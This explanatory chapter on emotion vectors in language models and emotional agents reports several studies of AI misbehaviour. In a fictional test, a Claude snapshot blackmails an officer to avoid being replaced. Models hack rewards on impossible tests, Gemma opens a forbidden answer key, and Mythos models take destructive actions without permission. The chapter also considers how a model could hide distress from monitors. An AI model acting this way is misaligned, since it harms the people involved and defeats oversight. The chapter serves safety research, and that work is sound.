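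*Steering* tests this by adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. Steering with "blissful" as the model read an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. The activity was the same each time, so its content can't explain the change. If two activities start out equal, a gain of 212 points raises the chance that the model picks the steered one from 50 to about 77 per cent, and a loss of 303 lowers it to about 15 per cent.

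These are stated preferences. The model chose between descriptions of two activities and didn't have to carry out either, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same vectors influence what it does during a task.

### Blackmail

In one test of behaviour, the model works as an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the chief technology officer, who is in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. The emails give the model a motive and the means for blackmail, though nobody suggests it.

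Anthropic ran this test on an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which blackmailed someone 22 per cent of the time without steering. The released model rarely does this, so the test's percentages don't apply to it. The snapshot suited the experiment because it is hard to see what reduces blackmail in a model that never blackmails anyone.

The "desperate" vector first became active while the model read other people's desperate emails, such as one in which the officer begs a colleague to keep quiet. At that point it represented the officer's desperation. It became active again when the model wrote as Alex, and peaked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. Its activity returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails.

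Steering with "desperate" made blackmail more frequent, and steering with "calm" made it less frequent. Subtracting "calm" produced particularly extreme responses, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

Anger had a less regular effect. A moderate amount increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat. A researcher who counted only blackmail would conclude that strong anger makes the model safer than moderate anger does, even though the officer is worse off than if he had been threatened and given in.

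Subtracting the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, as though it had removed a hesitation. An unpleasant emotion can therefore restrain a model, much as guilt is supposed to restrain a robot, and removing every negative emotion would be a poor way to make a model safe. "Calm" and "nervous" both worked against blackmail here, although people usually think of them as opposites, so a vector's effect on behaviour is hard to predict from its name alone.

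### Cheating on impossible tests

In another set of experiments, the model had to write programs to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. One task was to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. It then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut. A program using the shortcut passed the tests but would give wrong answers for lists without that property. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task.

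The "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, and peaked when the model considered cheating. It fell once the shortcut had passed the tests. Steering experiments on a set of similar tasks confirmed that the vector influenced cheating. Adding it increased cheating, while adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

When the researchers increased cheating by reducing "calm", the model wrote in capitals, asked whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebrated when the tests passed. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning was methodical, with no sign of emotion.

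The reverse happened in the random version of Aria, whose face showed emotions that no appraisal had produced. A lack of displayed emotion is therefore no more reliable as evidence of an agent's internal state than a visible display.

Steering, however, adds desperation without the repeated failures that would normally produce it. Those failures might also lead the model to complain in its text, so a model that becomes desperate in the ordinary way may be easier to recognise than a steered one. The experiment shows that the vector can affect behaviour invisibly, but not how often this happens without steering.

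DAYDREAMER imagined revenge to relieve a bad emotion. The language model's "desperate" representation became less active after the tests passed, but nothing in the experiment indicates that the model cheated to cause that drop. A simpler explanation is that it cheated to pass the tests.

### A new goal or a different weight

FEELER's rule for anger adds a goal. An emotion vector in a language model may also add one, or it may only change the weight of options that the model already represents.

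Most of the evidence suggests that emotion representations change how much weight the model gives to options and goals it already has. The snapshot blackmailed the officer in 22 per cent of cases without steering, so blackmail was already among its options. The emails also gave Alex a reason to prevent its replacement, so the goal was present too. In the coding tasks, the goal of passing the tests came from the instructions, and desperation made the model more likely to pursue it dishonestly. The delivery robot that squeezed past someone for fear of being late was a similar case.

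Suppose, for illustration, that an emotion multiplied the odds of an action by four. At 22 per cent, the odds of blackmail are 22 to 78, or about 0.28, and the emotion would raise them to 1.13, or a probability of 53 per cent. It would raise a probability of 1 per cent to only about 4 per cent, and a probability of zero would stay at zero. If vectors work roughly like this, their danger depends on what the model is already inclined to do, so the same amount of desperation could be harmless in one model and serious in another.

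Strong anger fits this picture less well. Telling the whole company about the affair gives up the threat that might have stopped the replacement. The officer is worse off and Alex gains nothing, as an observer would expect if the goal were revenge. Anger may have created such a goal. Or, as with the slammed door, it may have disrupted the model's planning, so that the model used the most damaging fact it had without working out the consequences.

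The test for an emotion-generated goal could distinguish such a goal from an outburst. A researcher could remove the threat of replacement from the emails, keep the affair, and steer the model with "angry" again. If the model still exposed the officer, its reason would be something other than self-preservation. If it also took several steps towards exposing him, such as waiting for the best moment, a goal would be a better explanation than an outburst.

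The evidence doesn't show that emotion vectors save computation. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word or part of a word it produces, whether or not an emotion vector is active. Desperation may change the total by shortening or lengthening the model's reasoning, but the experiments measured what the model chose, not how many options it considered. "Soft pruning" therefore refers only to the effect on the model's choice.

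Unlike a written rule, an emotion vector has no written conditions for an inspector to read and correct. The researchers can measure when it is active and what happens when they change it, but they can't delete the connection between desperation and cheating as a programmer would delete a line of code. A goal filter is similarly hard to apply, because the model has no list of goals for it to check.

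The same vector can also accompany good behaviour. When a user asked for help increasing the engagement of young, low-income people who were spending heavily, "angry" was active throughout the model's reasoning as it recognised the request was harmful. Anthropic observed this without steering, so it doesn't prove that anger contributed to the model's judgement. But activity of the "angry" vector alone is therefore a poor sign that the model is about to hurt someone.

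### Whether "emotion" is the right word

Anthropic uses the term *functional emotions* for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on human emotions and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. It states that the results don't show whether the model feels anything.

Someone could accept all the experiments and still object to the term. The "desperate" vector was active for the officer's emails as well as for Alex's decision, so it represents the concept of desperation, regardless of who is desperate. A novelist also uses a concept of desperation to write desperate characters, without being desperate. On this view, the model has knowledge about emotions and applies it to whichever character it is writing.

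The analogy works well for a model that is only writing a story, but less well for one that sends emails and writes programs, because the character's decisions are then the model's actions. If the model, acting as Alex, blackmails someone at a real company, that person receives the email. When the vector responds to the model's own failures and changes what the model does next, it meets much of the functional definition of an emotion.

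Emotion vectors in a language model don't fully match the emotions in Steunebrink and colleagues' logic, which have an intensity that lasts after the event and then fades. Anthropic found that Claude's vectors are mainly "local": they represent the emotion most relevant to what the model is reading or about to write, and don't continuously track how the assistant is doing. When Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's at the end. A designer therefore can't wait for a language model's anger to decay, as they could with a robot's, because the model doesn't store it. But the model uses the earlier text again for each new word, so a conversation full of failures could keep producing desperation for as long as it remains in the model's context.

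An emotion vector's name describes the text it came from, and may not describe what the vector represents in other contexts. Researchers labelled one vector "desperate" because it came from stories about desperate people. In a coding session, the same vector might represent something narrower, such as repeated failure with little time left. That description would explain the results equally well and be more useful to an engineer.

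Anthropic acknowledges the usual concern that attributing human emotions to AI systems can lead to misplaced trust or attachment, but argues that people who refuse to use psychological terms may miss important behaviour. The blackmail results support this argument to some extent, since people could have predicted the direction of desperation's effect from how it affects humans. The effect of strong anger on the model's leverage would have been harder to predict. Luo Lab, a research group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach anything about those in brains, but sees value in analysing a system in which researchers can inspect every component.

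### Evidence from other models

This evidence is limited because Anthropic studied only one of its own models, in scenarios its researchers constructed, and used an early snapshot for the blackmail test. Work on other models can help show whether the findings apply beyond that one.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tested nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Five were base models, which had only been pretrained, and four had also been trained to follow instructions. Steering moved all nine in the expected direction. The table shows how much the target emotion's activation changed in the five base models.

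| Base model | Parameters | Steering with "calm" | Steering with "desperate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | +56 | +88 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | +17 | +32 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | +67 | +115 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | +423 | +879 |
| Gemma-3 | 1 billion | +1,337 | +5,767 |

The study attributes much of the variation between models to differences in *anisotropy*, the tendency of a model's activations to point in similar directions. Comparing the raw numbers across models is therefore misleading, and a number a hundred times larger for Gemma-3 than for Llama does not mean that Gemma-3's emotions are a hundred times stronger. The results for base models support Anthropic's claim that emotion representations come from pretraining, since these models had never learned to act as an assistant. But a change in activation is a much weaker result than a change in the rate of blackmail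 or cheating.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) examines several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and uses a contrast between positive and negative instead of many separate emotions. Its vectors come from first-person passages of two to four sentences, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to express particular emotional states. The study averages the activations for the positive and the negative passages and adds the resulting vector at each model's middle layer, scaled to the size of that model's activations. This scaling addresses part of the problem in the table, because a vector of the same absolute size could have a negligible effect on one model and overwhelm another. The study also generated random vectors, which are a useful comparison because any large enough disturbance might change a model's choices, even one unrelated to emotion.

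*Do LLMs “Feel”?* examines which components inside a model produce emotional expression and how they work together. Researchers guide the model to express different emotions in response to texts that contain no emotion words, so differences in activation can't come from the input. This usefully complements Anthropic's method, which starts with stories that differ in content as well as emotion. But the paper studies how a model expresses emotions, and the coding experiments indicate that an emotion can change what a model does without appearing in what it writes.

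*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examines which emotion vectors lie close to each other. Even a perfect match in this geometry would be little evidence about behaviour. Human writing treats fear and anxiety as similar, so any model trained on it could place them close together without either one affecting its decisions. The most important claim for safety is that desperation makes a model more likely to blackmail or cheat. Testing this claim in other models requires ones that sometimes do these things without steering.

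---

**Note to the editor (not part of the section)**

I did not use S4, the full paper. According to the researcher's note, the tool marked it "not to be used" and gave an instruction not to look for it elsewhere, and the researcher asks you to confirm its use. I saw no confirmation, so the section relies on Anthropic's own summary (S5) instead. The 4,032 pairs, the correlations, the Elo shifts and the mean-subtraction and confound-removal steps come from your brief. The section is shorter without the sycophancy experiment and the blackmail and reward-hacking rates under steering. I can add these if you confirm that S4 may be used.

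## Training and monitoring a language model's emotions

A developer can change how a language model responds to failure or pressure by altering the text it learns from, the answers that training favours, or its activations. Most experiments so far have been on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google that becomes distressed when people repeatedly tell it that it is wrong.

### Choosing what the model reads

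Anthropic suggests adding texts to the pretraining data in which people stay resilient under pressure and show empathy without losing their composure. Suppose 100 texts in the data describe a programmer whose tests fail for the fifth time, and in 30 of them the programmer then panics. A model that has learned these frequencies gives panic a probability of about 0.3. Adding 100 texts in which the programmer calmly reports the problem lowers it to about 0.15. Real models generalise across millions of texts, so the change wouldn't match these numbers exactly. Anthropic proposes this as future work and hasn't reported an experiment.

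Pretraining may not matter most. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) had the base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue the same partial answers, and scored the continuations. The three base models were broadly similar. But when the opening was neutral, 2 per cent of continuations from Gemma's base version showed high frustration, compared with 6 per cent from its instruction-trained version and none from the instruction-trained Qwen and OLMo. Better pretraining data might still help all three models, but the difference between them arose in post-training.

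A cheaper approach is to fine-tune a finished model on documents written to change its emotions. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) did this to Gemma in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, using 15,172 documents about an invented field of research that presented failed attempts as a normal part of long projects. Gemma became less frustrated and broke fewer rules. However, when the researchers planted a wrong step in its arithmetic, it repaired the error less often than before, by 22.7 percentage points. It also flagged 21 per cent of correct solutions for fixing, up from 10 per cent, which a more relaxed attitude to mistakes can't explain. For a model that checks medicine orders, this loss of accuracy would outweigh the benefits.

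### Training on pairs of answers

Soligo and colleagues measured distress by giving a model a task and rejecting every answer, up to seven times. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, and 5 or more counted as high. One Gemma reply that scored 6 included the sentence "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." In the longest conversations, more than 70 per cent of Gemma's runs reached high frustration, compared with less than 1 per cent for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

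The user's rejections frustrated Gemma more than the impossible task did. When the user wrote only "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting its answers, its frustration did not rise. Gemma's own earlier replies also added to its frustration. When these were hidden, about 14 per cent of its replies to the puzzles were highly frustrated by the fifth turn, compared with roughly 80 per cent in the full conversations. An operator who can't retrain the model could therefore try removing distressed replies from its context.

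Asking for calm was less reliable. Reassuring sentences in the prompts lowered the average score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5 per cent of replies were still highly frustrated. Jhaveri and colleagues gave Gemma a set of 32 calm replies to complaints as examples, and this produced negative emotion instead of calm.

The reassured conversations did supply training material. Soligo and colleagues kept the calmest replies, deleted the reassurance from the prompts, and trained Gemma in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to reproduce 650 calm replies. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), it received 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated reply to the same puzzle, and learned to favour the calm one. For each pair, DPO reduces

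loss = −ln *σ*(*β* · [ln(*p*calm ÷ *q*calm) − ln(*p*frustrated ÷ *q*frustrated)])

*p* is the probability that the model now gives a reply, *q* is the probability before training, and *σ*(*x*) is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*x*)). *β*, which was 0.1 here, sets how strongly a change in these probabilities affects the loss. At the start every *p* equals its *q*, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the calm reply becomes twice as likely and the frustrated one half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.63, and training continues to make the calm reply more likely relative to the frustrated one.

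Supervised fine-tuning failed to reduce Gemma's frustration, and one version slightly increased it. Soligo and colleagues suspect that it made the replies longer, which left more room for emotional language. In one test, the average length rose from 447 to 1,074 words. Another possible reason is that supervised training only raises the probability of calm replies, whereas DPO also penalises frustrated ones.

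DPO reduced the share of highly frustrated replies from 35 to 0.3 per cent. The training pairs contained only number puzzles, but the improvement extended to factual questions, ordinary requests and hostile users. Gemma did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning. About two-thirds of the frustrated replies in the pairs scored only 3, so Gemma mostly learned to avoid mild frustration, which may have stopped severe frustration from developing.

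The trained model had not learned to recover from frustration once it had begun. When the researchers gave it most of an extremely frustrated reply to finish, 38 per cent of its continuations were still highly frustrated, about the same share as for the base model. It could therefore still produce frustrated replies in a conversation that had already gone badly, perhaps because another model wrote part of it.

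Jhaveri and colleagues had more success with supervised training on different material. They fine-tuned Gemma on 6,000 of its own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, narrated calmly, and on 1,500 episodes in which it found and fixed a planted error. Rejection then raised its frustration by 1.78 points less than before. With a neutral narration the reduction was 1.20 points, which was not significantly different, so the calm tone doesn't seem to explain the effect. Without the error-fixing episodes, the model became slightly worse at repairing wrong steps.

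### Steering during use and during training

Steering needs no retraining, because it only adds *α* · *v* to a layer's activations, where *v* is the vector and *α* sets the steering strength. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers can do this with *persona vectors*, which represent personality traits instead of emotions. An automated process starts from a written description of a trait and finds its vector by averaging and subtracting activations, much as for emotion vectors.

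A developer could subtract the "desperate" vector whenever a model is running. But emotion vectors represent an emotion regardless of who in the text has it, so this might also make a hospital chatbot worse at noticing a desperate patient. It is also hard to choose how strongly to apply a vector. When Jhaveri and colleagues added a small amount of a desperation vector to Gemma, rule-breaking fell by 4.0 percentage points, but a random vector of the same size lowered it by 4.2, so desperation itself seems to have made no difference at that strength.

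Developers can also steer a model during fine-tuning, by adding the trait they don't want it to learn. Suppose a company trains a model on customer-service logs full of exasperated replies, and reproducing them takes an activation of 3 along the "exasperated" direction. If the model starts at 0, training would normally change its weights until they produced the 3. If the developer adds 3 during training, the model can fit the logs without that change, and the activation returns to 0 when the developer stops adding it. In real training, the result won't be so exact. The method also requires the developer to know beforehand which trait the data will teach, so it can't guard against an unexpected one.

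### Monitoring

Anthropic proposes measuring emotion vectors during training and use, and examining a model's output more closely when desperation or panic rises. Because desperation may come before many kinds of bad behaviour, this could catch some that nobody thought to put on a list of forbidden behaviours.

Jhaveri and colleagues tested how well such a warning works. In 72 new scenarios, they gave Gemma up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then a chance to misbehave, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved 49 per cent of the time after seven neutral replies and 65 per cent after seven rejections. Almost all of the increase came from Gemma opening the answer key more often.

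Readings of the frustration and desperation vectors, taken just before each opportunity to misbehave, helped predict whether Gemma would do so, even after the researchers allowed for the number of rejections, whereas the frustration visible in its text did not. This supports monitoring the model's internal state, but the readings are weak predictors. A reading one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by about 1.3, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 57 per cent. That is enough to decide which sessions a reviewer should check first, but not to stop a session automatically.

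Anthropic has used a similar method on a larger scale. Its April 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview describes monitoring *features* during training. Features are directions that a second neural network finds when it breaks activations down into simpler parts, and some represent distress. The monitoring system flagged a transcript if a feature's peak was in the top 1 per cent of a comparison set. This rule produces many false alarms because, with 50 unrelated features, about 40 per cent of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most worrying ones.

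In one flagged episode, the model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without the tool to do so. As the model considered emptying the files instead, a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active. The model then emptied them. This solution was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally important. The feature's activation had pointed to a fault in the training task that a check of the finished work could easily have missed.

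Anthropic fixed some of the problems it found this way, but never used the features' activity as a training signal. This seems wise, because if training penalised high distress readings, the model could lower them either by becoming less distressed or by representing distress in a form the monitor doesn't detect. The developer would have no reliable way to tell which had happened.

### Removing distress or hiding it

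Training on the text alone carries a similar risk. Anthropic warns that teaching a model not to express emotion may leave the emotion representations in place and teach the model to mask them. Soligo and colleagues raise the same concern about their own method. Masking would remove the warning a user gets when a model complains before it cheats. Steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that desperation can increase cheating while the text stays calm.

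To find out what DPO had done to Gemma, Soligo and colleagues repeated it while letting only some layers change. Training only the layers from 40 onwards, which are closest to the output, barely helped, but training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training every layer. This suggests that DPO changed more than the choice of words, since one might expect the last layers to be enough for that. But a model may also settle the tone of a reply in its middle layers, so a change there could still be a change in expression.

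Soligo and colleagues also measured emotion by converting the activations of the model's middle layers into scores for about 1,200 emotion words. In a frustrated conversation, the original Gemma's anger score averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. When the trained model processed the same text, neither anger nor sadness exceeded 0.2. Using the same text matters because a calmer model would otherwise write calmer replies, which would keep its later activations calm. However, the scores measure how strongly the model tends towards emotion words, so they might also be low in a model that had learned to hide its distress. They acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect when measurements can only be checked against the text.

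If training had only taught Gemma to sound calm, it should break rules as often as before, so its behaviour is a check that doesn't depend on its words. Jhaveri and colleagues gave each trained version the same conversations, in which the original Gemma had received seven rejections, and measured the next reply. The table shows the change from the original model, with the results of the separate repair test in the last column.

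| Training | Frustration in the text (0–10) | Frustration vector (standard deviations) | Misbehaviour (percentage points) | Repair of wrong steps (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm narration with review | −1.47 | −0.42 | −18.5 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral narration with review | −0.68 | −0.31 | −16.3 | About the same |
| Calm narration without review | −0.77 | −0.32 | −11.7 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
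| Joyful character | −2.02 | −0.66 | −29.2 | −5.2 |
| Documents about failure | −1.19 | −1.07 | −39.1 | −22.7 |

In every version, the text, the vector and the misbehaviour changed in the same direction, which masking would not produce. The documents about failure had the largest effect on the vector, cancelling most of the 1.21 standard deviations that rejection had added, but the joyful character changed the text more.

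But a model can misbehave less without being less distressed. The three narrated versions also broke fewer rules after neutral conversations, and rejection still caused about as much extra misbehaviour as before. They may have become more obedient in general while frustration affected them as much as before. Only the joyful character and the documents clearly reduced the effect of rejection, and they also damaged error correction the most.

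The vector can also be inaccurate. If training rotated the direction that represents frustration by 60 degrees, a vector found in the original model would show an equally strong state as only half as strong. Researchers could test for this by training a model to write calmly but break rules after repeated failure. Since they would know that something was hidden, they could check which measurements detected it.

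For Gemma, the evidence favours the view that training changed the model's internal states rather than only hiding them in its output, at least for DPO and the documents about failure. This finding may not apply to stronger models. Soligo and colleagues point out that Gemma's incoherent breakdowns suggest it can't control its output strategically when strong emotion representations are active. A more capable model might be able to control its output in that state.

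### When calm makes a model careless

All of these interventions are based on the assumption that a calmer model is safer. This was true of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering with "calm" reduced both blackmail and cheating. But in a different kind of test, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was less safe when it was calmer.

Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which the model had done something hard to reverse without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session off just before the harmful step and let the model continue while steering it with emotion vectors. Steering with "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while frustration and paranoia made it deliberate more and take fewer. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active on average before destructive actions than before harmless pauses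 to think.

Anthropic compares this to people, whose bad moods can make them brood and feel less able to act. On this account, positive emotion pushes the model to act at once, and negative emotion makes it stop and notice the risk. This may also explain why the two models differ. In the blackmail test, the model arrived at the threat by reasoning, so more deliberation didn't protect against it. In the coding sessions, the danger was acting without thinking. Alternatively, "peaceful" may represent a routine situation in which nothing can go wrong, so the vector makes the model underestimate the danger.

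The joyful version of Gemma also caught fewer planted errors than the original, 24.5 per cent compared with 40.5 per cent, perhaps because a model trained to be cheerful is less likely to find fault with its own work. The joyful version misbehaved less overall in tests that included agreeing with a false claim, so the results don't support Jhaveri and colleagues' expectation that models in very positive states will flatter users and comply too readily.

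Making models miserable would not solve the problem. Jhaveri and colleagues describe work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg in which steering with a "pain" vector raised the share of harmful choices from at most 4 per cent to between 25 and 75 per cent, while a fear vector of the same size had no such effect. "Negative" is evidently too broad a category, since frustration made Mythos Preview more careful, but pain made other models choose harmful actions more often and desperation led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to cheat.

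In the experiments on Mythos Preview, persona vectors for "cautious", "analytical" and "perfectionist" also increased deliberation and reduced destructive actions. This suggests that care is a better target, since a developer can encourage it without adding frustration or paranoia. But deliberation only helps if it affects the decision. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, a later model, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates that it is aware these actions are transgressive.

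## Testing an agent with emotions before use

Calm made one Claude model safer and another more reckless, so a designer can't tell from an emotion's name how it will affect an agent and has to test the finished agent. The tests should measure separately whether the emotion helps the agent do its job and whether it makes the agent harm others, because a single score would mix the two. If anger made the delivery robot shove its way through crowds and complete 5 per cent more deliveries, a count of deliveries would show only the improvement.

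### Measuring whether an emotion helps

In *How to Determine the Utility of Emotions* (2004), the AI researcher Matthias Scheutz described a four-step method for testing whether an emotion is useful to an agent. The tester first defines the emotion by its place in the agent's architecture (the agent's components and their connections), then builds agents with and without it for the same task. The tester then runs both kinds in many different conditions and compares how well they perform relative to the resources they use.

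The definition comes first because a label can be misleading about what a state does. Scheutz mentions a system whose "surprise" was a response to loud noises. Surprise normally means that a prediction has failed, so "startle" would have been a better name. In *Agents with or without Emotions?* (2002), Scheutz complains that researchers rarely explain what kind of state they have built or why it deserves its label. For the delivery robot, fear might usefully be defined as a number that rises when the robot predicts a collision, fades over time, and removes actions that bring the robot closer to people.

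The two versions should differ only in the emotion. A contribution to the *AISB2004 Affective proceedings* (2004) warns that a competition between agents built on different theories of emotion would be very hard to interpret, because perception, memory, planning and other components also affect the result. A third version, in which the emotion starts at random moments, is also useful. If random fear helps the robot as much as appraised fear does, the benefit may come simply from driving slowly, which a lower speed limit would also achieve.

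The tester then varies the environment, such as the number of people in the corridor, and the emotion's settings, such as how quickly fear fades. The resources the agent uses also matter, because an emotion may save computation without improving the result. Scheutz, in *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, gives the example of two chess programs, one that searches through possible moves and one that chooses by emotion. The emotional program may lose more games but win more for each unit of computation. It uses resources to keep its components in place, run their processes, and perform operations such as interrupting one process to start another.

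Suppose the robot makes 95 deliveries on time using 4 units of computation without fear, and 90 using 2 units with fear. Fear then raises the number of punctual deliveries per unit of computation from about 24 to 45. But a useless robot that made only 10 punctual deliveries with 0.1 units would score 100 on this measure. A hospital should therefore set a minimum level of performance and compare computation only among versions that reach it.

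Scheutz calls one design *relatively* better than another if its best setting outperforms every setting of the other, and *absolutely* better if it outperforms the other at every setting they share. If the robot's fear helps only when it fades at exactly the right speed, the advantage is relative, and a small error in that speed could remove it.

### What the early experiments found

Scheutz and his colleagues tested these ideas mainly on simulated creatures that had to find food. The experiments are more than twenty years old, and the creatures' emotions were much simpler than those in most of the designs above. Their "fear" and "anger" mostly added up recent alarms and involved little that resembled an appraisal.

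The clearest numbers are for hunger, which is a motivation rather than an emotion, but the method of comparison is the same. In *Affect and Agent Control*, Scheutz and Sloman (2001) compared agents that always headed for food with agents that headed for it only when their energy was low. Agents died if they ran out of energy or touched a lethal object or another agent. The table shows the number of agents alive after 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs that each started with five agents of each kind present.

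| Lethal objects (static + moving) | Separate groups: without hunger | Separate groups: with hunger | Mixed group: without hunger | Mixed group: with hunger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 0 | 17.2 |
| 10 + 10 | 11.9 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 14.5 |
| 30 + 30 | 7.5 | 13.0 | 0 | 15.1 |
| 50 + 50 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Agents with hunger left food alone when they didn't need it, so they spread out and their offspring had fewer competitors nearby. The benefit depended on the measure of success. When the agents couldn't reproduce, those without hunger almost always did slightly better. Hunger also helped less as food became scarcer, because an agent that waits until it is hungry may then find nothing to eat.

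Testing each kind of agent separately can be misleading, because an agent that does well among its own kind may fail among others. Scheutz and Schermerhorn (2003), in *The Role of Social Control Systems in Conflict Resolution*, ran 40 simulations for each combination of agents, which differed in how often they fought rather than retreated when they met. In groups of one kind, timid agents, which always retreated, survived about as well as agents that sometimes fought, while aggressive agents, which always fought, had about a third as many survivors. But timid agents died out when competing with agents that sometimes fought. Similarly, a hospital could get good results from testing a fleet of fearful robots alone, then find that they never reach the lift once another company's robots arrive.

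Scheutz and Schermerhorn also predicted that agents would do better if they could recognise how aggressive an opponent was, but in groups of one kind, agents with this ability did no better. The researchers suggest that the simulated world may have been too empty, or food too plentiful, for the ability to matter.

The evidence that anger helps agents survive is weak. In the 2004 experiment, contact with another agent raised an agent's anger, and angrier agents were more likely to fight. After 40 runs of 10,000 steps each, angry agents at their best setting had more survivors than agents without anger. If anger had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur less than 9 per cent of the time (*p* < 0.09). Scheutz concluded that anger was useful for survival, although the result was not significant at his 5 per cent limit.

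Picking the best setting weakens the result further. If anger had no effect and a researcher tested 20 independent settings, the chance of at least one result with *p* < 0.09 would be 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85 per cent. The measure also doesn't show whether anger is safe, because an agent that survives by fighting others for their food still counts as a success.

In *The Evolution of Simple Affective States in Multi-Agent Environments*, Scheutz let fear and anger develop through random mutations over 400 to 500 generations. Agents were still alive at the end of only 8 of 20 runs. Each surviving group had two connections that could become emotional, one for obstacles and one for other agents. Of these 16 connections, five were strong enough to count as fear and three as anger. Scheutz concluded that both emotions were likely to evolve, but in his later review of the same work he said this only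 of fear. Eight surviving groups are too few to establish whether both are likely to evolve.

Adding connections between emotions had mixed results. In *The Evolution of Affective States and Social Control*, Scheutz compared agents whose emotions could influence only their behaviour with more complex agents whose emotions could also influence one another. With small mutations, the more complex agents survived in 17 of 20 runs and the simpler ones in 13. With large mutations, the more complex agents survived in only 8 runs and the simpler ones in 15, because evolution had too many possible settings to search. Neither kind survived in a world with 70 obstacles.

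Some of the best results came from a strategy that needs no emotion. In *The Utility of Adaptation vs. Signaling Action Tendencies in the Competition*, Scheutz compared eight kinds of agent over 40 runs. Social agents did best if they also took turns at winning conflicts. If winning is worth 10 and giving way is worth 2, taking turns gives each agent an average of 6 per conflict and avoids a long fight. The later review reports that agents that simply tallied past wins and losses also outperformed agents with mood-like states such as general anxiety. Two delivery robots that keep meeting at the same lift could use such a tally.

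A designer therefore needs to compare the robot with an identical one without fear, to see what fear contributes, and with the best available design without emotions, to see whether fear is worth building. Scheutz reports that emotional agents beat agents with sophisticated planning in several foraging and survival tasks once he accounted for the resources that planning uses. However, most of these experiments used one overall figure for resources instead of the detailed breakdown that his method recommends, so which agent won depended on the figure he chose for planning.

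### Provoking the agent

Testing can reveal harm caused by an agent's anger only if the agent meets an obstacle. In a *provocation test*, the tester blocks one of the agent's goals under varied circumstances, with the emotion switched on in some runs and off in others. The tester should also include runs in which nothing blocks the goal, and should use a simulation or padded dummies instead of patients.

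| What the tester varies | The delivery robot's case | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to blame | A fallen panel, a patient who has fainted, or a porter who ignores a request blocks the corridor | The robot blames the panel or the patient |
| Whether the blame is true | A false report names a nurse who was on another floor | A goal against the nurse survives a correction |
| Harmless alternatives | The other wing is closed and the loudspeaker is off | The robot pushes instead of using its safe default |
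| Strength of the provocation | The robot meets one blockage or ten in a row | A harmful goal appears only after several blockages |
| Whether the original goal still matters | The medicine has already arrived | The robot keeps following the porter |

The false report lets testers distinguish two faults. The robot's rule for anger is dangerous if it produces a goal to make the nurse wait for her deliveries, even if she did leave the trolley there. If the robot only asks her to move a trolley that isn't hers, its goal is harmless, but its method of assigning blame needs to be improved.

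Removing the alternatives also matters because a robot may choose a harmful option only when it has no better one. A robot that always reroutes in the test might push when building work closes the other wing. Scarcity can have a similar effect. Quartz's *Google’s AI got “highly aggressive” when competition got stressful* describes a fruit-picking game in which agents became more aggressive when there were fewer apples. The tester should therefore vary how many lifts and charging points the robots share.

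The tester should log the robot's goals as well as its actions, because the robot may have a harmful goal that it has not yet found a way to achieve. Suppose that at two o'clock a rule gives the robot the goal of punishing the nurse, but she is with a patient and the run ends ten minutes later. A log of actions would show only that the robot waited. For every new goal, the log should contain the rule that created it, the person it concerns, its weight, the options that remained after pruning, and when it ended. The tester can then continue the run and give the robot an opportunity to act on the goal, such as finding the nurse in a storeroom.

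Logging only the agent's goals isn't enough, because anger connected directly to the motors can affect how the agent moves without creating a goal. The log should also include speed, distance from people and the force of any contact.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a tester provokes each version of the robot 300 times. These counts are invented, but they show how to read such a test.

| Version | Provoked runs | Runs with a harmful goal | Rate |
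|---|---|---|---|
| With anger | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| Without anger | 300 | 3 | 1% |

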